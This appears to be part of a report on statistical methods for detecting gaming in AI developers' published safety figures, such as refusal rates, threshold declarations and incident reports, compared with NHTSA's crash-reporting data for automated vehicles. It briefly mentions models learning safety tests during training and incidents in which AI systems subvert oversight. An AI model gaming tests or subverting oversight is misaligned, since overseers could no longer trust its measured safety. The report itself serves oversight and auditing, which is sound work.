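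Developers face the most pressure to get good scores just before a release, when a poor result could delay the product. The developer chooses the test, runs it or hires someone to run it, and decides which results to publish. A refusal rate can be too high, because a model that refuses harmless requests annoys customers. System cards may therefore report separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, and a lower rate is better for harmless ones.

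### Threshold declarations

A large developer in California must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, and what protections it applies as a result. The developer chooses its own thresholds and may set several levels, so two companies can test equally capable models and honestly make different declarations.

A developer that declares a model has crossed a threshold may have to add expensive protections or delay its release, so it has a reason to place a borderline model below the threshold. It may also have reasons to place the model above it, such as wanting to advertise the model's capabilities or to be cautious when a test is inconclusive. Because a large developer can be fined under the law for failing to follow its framework, it also has a reason to promise only what it can easily deliver.

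The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An analyst can therefore date each threshold change and check which models followed it. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A borderline judgement would often qualify for this exemption.

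Regulators also receive some information that the public does not. Under the EU's code, a provider sends the AI Office a report on each model's risks and protections before placing the model on the market. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer can use a model internally long before it publishes a system card, so these confidential summaries may contain the earliest official record of a dangerous ability.

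## Which tests would work on AI developers' figures?

Most of the tests need more data than AI developers publish. Only comparing category shares works on their current figures, and it can show that something changed but not why.

| Test | Verdict | Main reason | Minimum data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-up just inside a target | Internal records only | System cards give one score per model, and the scores rarely share a target | About 150 results close to one fixed target |
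| Gap or jump at a reporting cutoff | Internal records only | Published totals leave out events below the cutoff | A log of about 150 events near the cutoff, reported or not |
| Series that is too smooth | Internal records only, for now | Anthropic's series has only four half-yearly values | About 36 monthly counts under one definition |
| Shift between categories | Published figures | Some developers publish both the parts and the total | Counts for every category in two periods, under one definition |
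| Odd digits | Unsuitable | The figures are rounded, cover a narrow range or come from machines | About 250 unrounded numbers that people entered by hand |

In Anthropic's figures on appeals against bans, the share of appeals that succeeded rose in the first half of 2026. A category test gives the rise a z-value of about 53, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but the test cannot show what caused the rise.

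A smoothness test on four half-yearly values would be nearly useless. If someone had halved the variance, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect this only about 13% of the time. Anthropic's totals have also grown too fast for such a test.

Digit tests would reveal little about most of these figures. A total published as 1.45 million has been rounded, so its last digits are missing, and most good refusal rates begin with 9, so their first digits hardly vary. Internal logs are more precise, but computers write most of them, without the human preference for certain digits that these tests can detect. The tests might work on damage estimates that staff type into incident reports, if a developer ever had several hundred of them.

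None of the five tests works on a declaration that a model is below a capability threshold, because each declaration is a single judgement about one model. An auditor has to examine the evidence for that judgement instead.

### How many reports a test needs

Suppose that honest incident reports near a cutoff are equally likely to fall on either side, and an analyst predicts that gaming will push them to the lower side. If all of four reports fall there, the p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%. If all of five do, it is 1/32, or 3.1%, so the test needs at least five reports to reach the 5% level. An analyst who would suspect gaming if the reports clustered on either side needs at least six.

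Five reports are enough only when the gaming is extreme. If it produces a 60:40 split instead of 50:50, all five reports will fall on the lower side only 8% of the time. For 80% power, the number of reports has to be about

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 153

Here 1.645 is the z-value for a one-sided 5% test, 0.842 is the z-value for 80% power, and 0.1 is the difference between 60% and 50%. The calculation assumes honest reports are spread evenly around the cutoff. McCrary's test allows for a slope but has 4.8 times the variance, which would raise the requirement to about 730.

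Public incident reports will not reach these numbers soon. If ten developers each had three incidents a year close to the same cutoff, 153 reports would take five years to collect. Pooling the reports would also require assuming that all ten behaved alike, so one dishonest developer could go unnoticed among nine honest ones.

Another difficulty is that many of the legal cutoffs have no numerical scale. An analyst can measure how far a spill was from 100 litres, but not how far a model was from deceiving its developer. For these cutoffs, someone has to reread the incidents and classify them again.

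### Refusal rates that are too steady

A refusal rate is a share of a known number of prompts, so its chance variation is easy to calculate. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful prompts in the long run, and the developer tests each release on 1,000 fresh prompts drawn at random from a much larger pool. The standard error is

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000) = 0.0031

or about 0.3 percentage points. The developer should expect ten failures on average, but anything from 4 to 16 would be ordinary. Published rates should therefore range from about 98.4% to 99.6%, even if the model never changes.

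In an invented example, eight successive releases are each tested on 1,000 prompts and score 99.0%, 99.1%, 99.0%, 98.9%, 99.0%, 99.0%, 99.1% and 98.9%. Each release therefore fails on between 9 and 11 prompts. If the prompts were drawn afresh at random for each release, scores this steady would occur less than once in 1,000 times. Real releases also differ in quality, which should make the scores vary more.

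The test needs unrounded scores. A developer that rounds to whole percentages will report 99% whenever there are 6 to 14 failures, which happens in about 85% of tests of this model, so eight identical scores of 99% would be unremarkable.

### The same prompts every time

The inference also fails if the developer reuses its prompts. Suppose ten of the 1,000 prompts use a trick that works on every release, and every release refuses the other 990. Each release will then score exactly 99.0%, even if the developer reports every score honestly.

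With fixed prompts, the variance of the number of failures is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that the model fails on prompt i. If 20 prompts each have a 50% chance of causing a failure and the rest never do, the model still fails ten times on average, but the variance is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, about half the 9.9 expected with fresh prompts. If ten prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, the variance is zero.

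Similar prompts have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and words each one in ten ways, and the model either refuses all ten versions or none. The 1,000 prompts then give only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 1 percentage point instead of 0.3. Scores that varied by 0.3 points would be suspiciously smooth, but an analyst who treated the prompts as independent would consider them normal.

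An analyst therefore must know how the developer chose its prompts before judging whether the scores are too steady. The developer could explain this in two sentences of its system card, by stating how many prompts were new and how many were variations on the same scenario.

### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Among AI products, automated vehicles have the most detailed public incident records. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes. The order covers automated driving systems (ADS), which are designed to do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time during the crash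 or in the 30 seconds before it.

Companies have no crash target to meet, but reporting a crash can lead to a defect investigation, and hiding one can lead to a fine. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives the maximum fine for late, incomplete or untruthful reports as $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. California's maximum fine for an unreported AI incident is $1 million.

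The file is large enough for several of the tests. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) used 2,703 rows with 137 fields each, covering 2021 to July 2024. The rows outnumber the crashes because a company files a new version when it updates a report, and several companies may report the same crash.

No published study appears to have tested the file for gaming. Researchers have mainly used it to look for patterns in crashes or, as in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. That comparison is difficult because companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drove. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the reports are useful for monitoring incidents, but that counts without mileage depend on fleet size and driving conditions as well as on the system's behaviour.

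### The rule change of June 2025

NHTSA changed the order on 16 June 2025. Before then, according to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), companies had to report every ADS crash they knew of, but only severe Level 2 crashes. The new version sets a five-day deadline for any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies to ADS crashes in which a vehicle has to be towed away, but towing alone does not make a Level 2 crash reportable.

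Companies now have until the 15th of the following month to report less severe ADS crashes, and must report them only if they cause property damage. If the expected damage is $1,000 or less, a company must report the crash only if its vehicle hit another vehicle or object, or was the only vehicle involved. For example, it must still report a crash in which its robotaxi scratches a parked car, but not one in which another driver lightly bumps the robotaxi from behind.

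Several of these changes would alter the data even if companies behaved exactly as before.

| Change | Effect on the public file |
|---|---|
| New damage limit for minor ADS crashes | Fewer ADS crashes |
| One company's report is usually enough | Fewer duplicates |
| No report required for a month without incidents | Silence may mean no crashes or no reporting |
| NHTSA's charts sort crashes by the system in use, not the system fitted | Some crashes may change category |

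Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) objected that the new order removed some required reporting and did little about companies that underreport. The end of monthly "no incident" reports makes underreporting harder to detect, because a company that reports none of its crashes in a month no longer has to file a false statement that NHTSA could disprove.

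An analyst can separate the effect of the rule change from that of companies' conduct by looking at crashes that were reportable both before and after the change. The table shows an invented robotaxi operator that drives the same distance in both years. In the last column, its staff also misreport 20 crashes that its vehicles caused, describing them as light bumps from other drivers.

| Minor crashes | Year before | Year after, new rule only | Year after, new rule and false descriptions |
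|---|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi hit something | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Another vehicle hit it, damage over $1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Another vehicle hit it, damage up to $1,000 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total reported | 200 | 110 | 90 |

The total falls sharply in both scenarios, so it does little to distinguish them. The file from before the change recorded property damage only as yes, no or unknown, so an analyst could not have calculated beforehand that the new rule would remove exactly 90 crashes. But the rule should not affect the first row, and its fall from 60 to 40 has a z-value of 2.0. This is only modest evidence because better software could also have prevented 20 crashes. The analyst would have to identify these crashes from the fields for vehicle movement and damage, and from the written accounts.

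### Late and batched reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla, whose cars offer Level 2 driver assistance, after finding that the company had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. The order then in force had required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. According to Claims Journal (2025), the audit was to examine the cause of the delays and Tesla's measures to prevent more.

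A technical fault would explain a batch of late reports well, since a company that repairs one may suddenly find many old crashes. It would explain the rolling reports less well, though staff could have worked through a backlog gradually. A fault in receiving data from cars should also have delayed reports of minor and severe crashes about equally, and should not have delayed reports of crashes that Tesla first learned about from the police or a customer. A technical fault would therefore be a poorer explanation if the late reports were mostly of severe crashes or came from all kinds of sources.

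The public file allows part of this check. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields used before June 2025, including the crash date, the date the company received notice, the submission date and the source of the notice. NHTSA's computer records the submission date, so the company cannot backdate it, but the company supplies the notice date.

However, the public dates show only the month and year. A report with a notice date in March and a submission date in April could have taken anywhere from one day to 60. If the submission date is in May, the report took at least 31 days, so it was late. An analyst can therefore use the file to detect delays of months, like Tesla's, but not a report that arrived on day eight or a cluster of reports on day five.

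The deadline for reporting a crash starts when the company receives information about it from any source, such as a vehicle's data, a customer or the news, even if the company has not verified the facts. New York's deadline for AI incidents starts only after the company has reached a conclusion.

### What the crash file can and cannot test

The public file cannot support a density test at the $1,000 damage limit because it leaves out most crashes below the limit, and the older data contain no damage amounts. It cannot support one at the 30-second limit either, because it shows which system was in use but not how many seconds before the crash the system switched off. A company's own vehicle logs should include that time. If they showed 40 crashes in which the system switched off 25 to 30 seconds beforehand and 90 in which it switched off 30 to 35 seconds beforehand, an auditor would want the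 company to explain the difference.

Category tests are more promising. NHTSA keeps each version of an updated report, so an analyst can see whether a company later lowered the severity of an injury. Honest updates should go in both directions, since an injury may turn out to be less serious than first reported, or the company may learn after a few days that someone went to hospital. A company whose updates nearly always lower the severity would stand out. The version history may be incomplete, though, because a company can ask NHTSA to replace a report that contains an error.

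The classification of a system as ADS or Level 2 also matters, because a company has to report more kinds of crash for an ADS. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies sometimes misclassified systems, in both directions, under earlier versions of the order. NHTSA is working with them to correct this, so a sudden shift between the categories may come from the corrections.

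A smoothness test is possible for companies with many crashes each month. The rules were stable for about 25 months between the changes of May 2023 and June 2025. Over that period, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect a halved variance roughly 70% of the time if the fleet stayed the same size. A growing fleet adds variation, so the analyst should remove the trend first.

Some fields in the older file allow digit tests, including the car's odometer reading and the time of the crash. Too many odometer readings ending in 00 would suggest that staff estimated the mileage, but companies have no obvious reason to falsify it.

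Comparisons between companies need particular care because some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost at once, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better data. An honest company with poor data can therefore look like one that hides crashes. To tell them apart, an analyst could match the file with police records, just as hospital records can reveal unreported workplace injuries.

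### Outsiders' tests as backchecks

An outsider can repeat a safety test on an AI model years later if the developer keeps a copy of the model and the software around it, whereas no one can repeat a past measurement of an emergency department or a factory chimney.

Simply comparing scores is a poor backcheck, because they can differ for reasons other than misreporting. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and an outside laboratory finds that it refused 970 of a different 1,000. The z-value is 3.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the laboratory may have written harder prompts or tested a different version of the model. It may also have tested the model through a different product, with different instructions or without the filter that blocks some requests before they reach the model.

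The refusal rate also depends on how many times a tester submits each prompt. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time someone submits a prompt, it has a 9.6% chance of giving at least one in ten independent attempts. A developer that tries each prompt once and a laboratory that tries ten times could honestly report refusal rates of 99% and 90.4% for the same model.

Errors by the people or programs that grade the answers can also create a gap. If a grader mistakes 1% of refusals for harmful answers, a model with 10 real failures in 1,000 answers will appear to have about 20.

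In a proper backcheck, an outsider reruns a random sample of the developer's prompts on the same model version with the same settings, then compares the results prompt by prompt. In an invented example, the two sets of results disagree on 14 prompts. On 12 of them the developer recorded a refusal and the outsider got a harmful answer, and on the other two the reverse happened. If the disagreements came only from randomness in the model's answers, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this favourable to the developer would occur 0.65% of the time. A third person should then grade both sets of answers without knowing which is which, to rule out a difference in grading.

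The outsider should also try new prompts from the same source. A model that refuses 99% of the developer's prompts but only 95% of comparable new ones may have learned the test during training. The reported 99% would be accurate but unrepresentative, like readings from Chinese air monitors where officials had cleaned only the air nearby.

Outsiders rarely have the access these tests require. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Public information seldom gives the exact conditions of a developer's test or shows whether the developer withheld bad results.

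### Disclosures that would make testing possible

Four kinds of disclosure would make most of these tests possible. Each would weaken confidentiality or security, but developers could limit the harm by changing what they publish or who sees it.

| Disclosure | What it would allow | Main risk | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates when an incident occurred and when the developer detected, classified and reported it | Tests for late reports, batches and delayed decisions | A date may identify a victim or an unrepaired weakness | Number of days between the steps |
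| Unrounded numerators and denominators | Tests for smooth series and category shifts | Totals may reveal how much customers use a product | Delayed publication, or access for auditors only |
| Logs of changed definitions and reclassified incidents | Separating new rules from new conduct | Descriptions may reveal security methods | Public list of changes, with details for auditors |
| Random re-examination by outsiders | An estimate of how many labels are wrong | Outsiders see private conversations and harmful material | Review on the developer's premises |

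The number of days between the steps would be especially useful because it reveals little else. Suppose a developer detects an incident 40 days after it occurred, takes 14 days to classify it and reports it a day later. From those three numbers, readers could tell whether the developer met a 15-day deadline and which steps took the most time, without learning the date of the incident. NHTSA protects privacy by removing the day from every date, which also removes most of the evidence of whether reports met its five-day deadline. It could publish the number of days from notice to submission instead.

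A log of changes would help readers interpret revised figures. Tesla, for instance, has revised the crash rates in its safety reports. If a company keeps the old figure beside the new one and explains the difference, an analyst can check whether most revisions make the company look better.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the prompts used in safety tests, because publishing them would give criminals a list of requests to try, and developers could train their models to refuse those exact prompts. But developers could keep the wording secret and still publish the number of prompts, how many they reused and how many the model refused.

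NHTSA's order is a useful model for deciding what to withhold. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the system's version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account. NHTSA publishes most of the rest, apart from personal details. A similar rule for AI incidents could keep the technical description confidential but make the category, severity and delays public.

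Combining several companies' figures protects confidentiality better but weakens the tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments develop confidential reporting systems, perhaps with industry-wide totals, for figures such as the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. Suppose ten companies average 40 incidents a month each, and one of them reports a made-up 40 every month. The variance of the combined count falls only from 400 to 360, which no test could reliably detect in a few years of monthly data. The government would therefore need to test each company's series before adding them up.

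### What auditors could run now

Auditors with access to a developer's internal records could start with the log of every safety test it ran. A developer can repeat a test and publish only the best run, which improves the published score without altering any result. If the model's true refusal rate is 99%, the best of five runs, each on 1,000 fresh prompts, will average about 99.4%.

Repeating a test matters most when the true rate is close to the target. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it refuses at least 99% of prompts, and its true refusal rate is 98.8%. The model has about a 35% chance of passing one test, but an 88% chance of passing at least one of five. A log of all five runs would show the repeated testing, while the system card might show only a pass.

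If the developer has run many tests against the same release target of 99%, the auditor can also check whether scores just above 99% greatly outnumber scores just below it. Such an excess could be a sign of gaming, but it can also arise honestly, because developers often improve a model after a narrow failure and test it again. The auditor should therefore check whether the model changed between the runs.

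Staff may log an incident as high severity and lower the rating later. An auditor with access to the incident records can compare the dates of these reductions with the reporting deadline. Many reductions on day 14 of a 15-day limit would suggest that the deadline influenced the decision, although investigators may also finish their work when it is due.

The auditor should then draw a random sample of the incidents the developer decided not to report and have outsiders classify them without seeing the original decision. This requires no assumption about how honestly reported figures would be distributed, and it works with far fewer incidents than a density test. But if 5% of the unreported incidents should have been reported, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

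If about 3% of account bans were wrong, an auditor could estimate that share to within about one percentage point by reviewing a random sample of 1,000 bans.

All these checks assume that the records are complete. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The auditor relies more on information from the company at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They recommend the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI, and the next level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

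An auditor can still make it harder to hide records by collecting them from more than one place. A safety test uses computing time, so the system that allocates computers should have a record of each run. If that system shows nine runs of a test and the safety team's log shows five, the auditor should ask for the records of the other four.

The auditor's independence matters as much as access. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Gujarat's reform addressed this problem by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues also want to protect audit criteria against gaming. For example, a developer could know that auditors will re-examine some unreported incidents, but not which ones.
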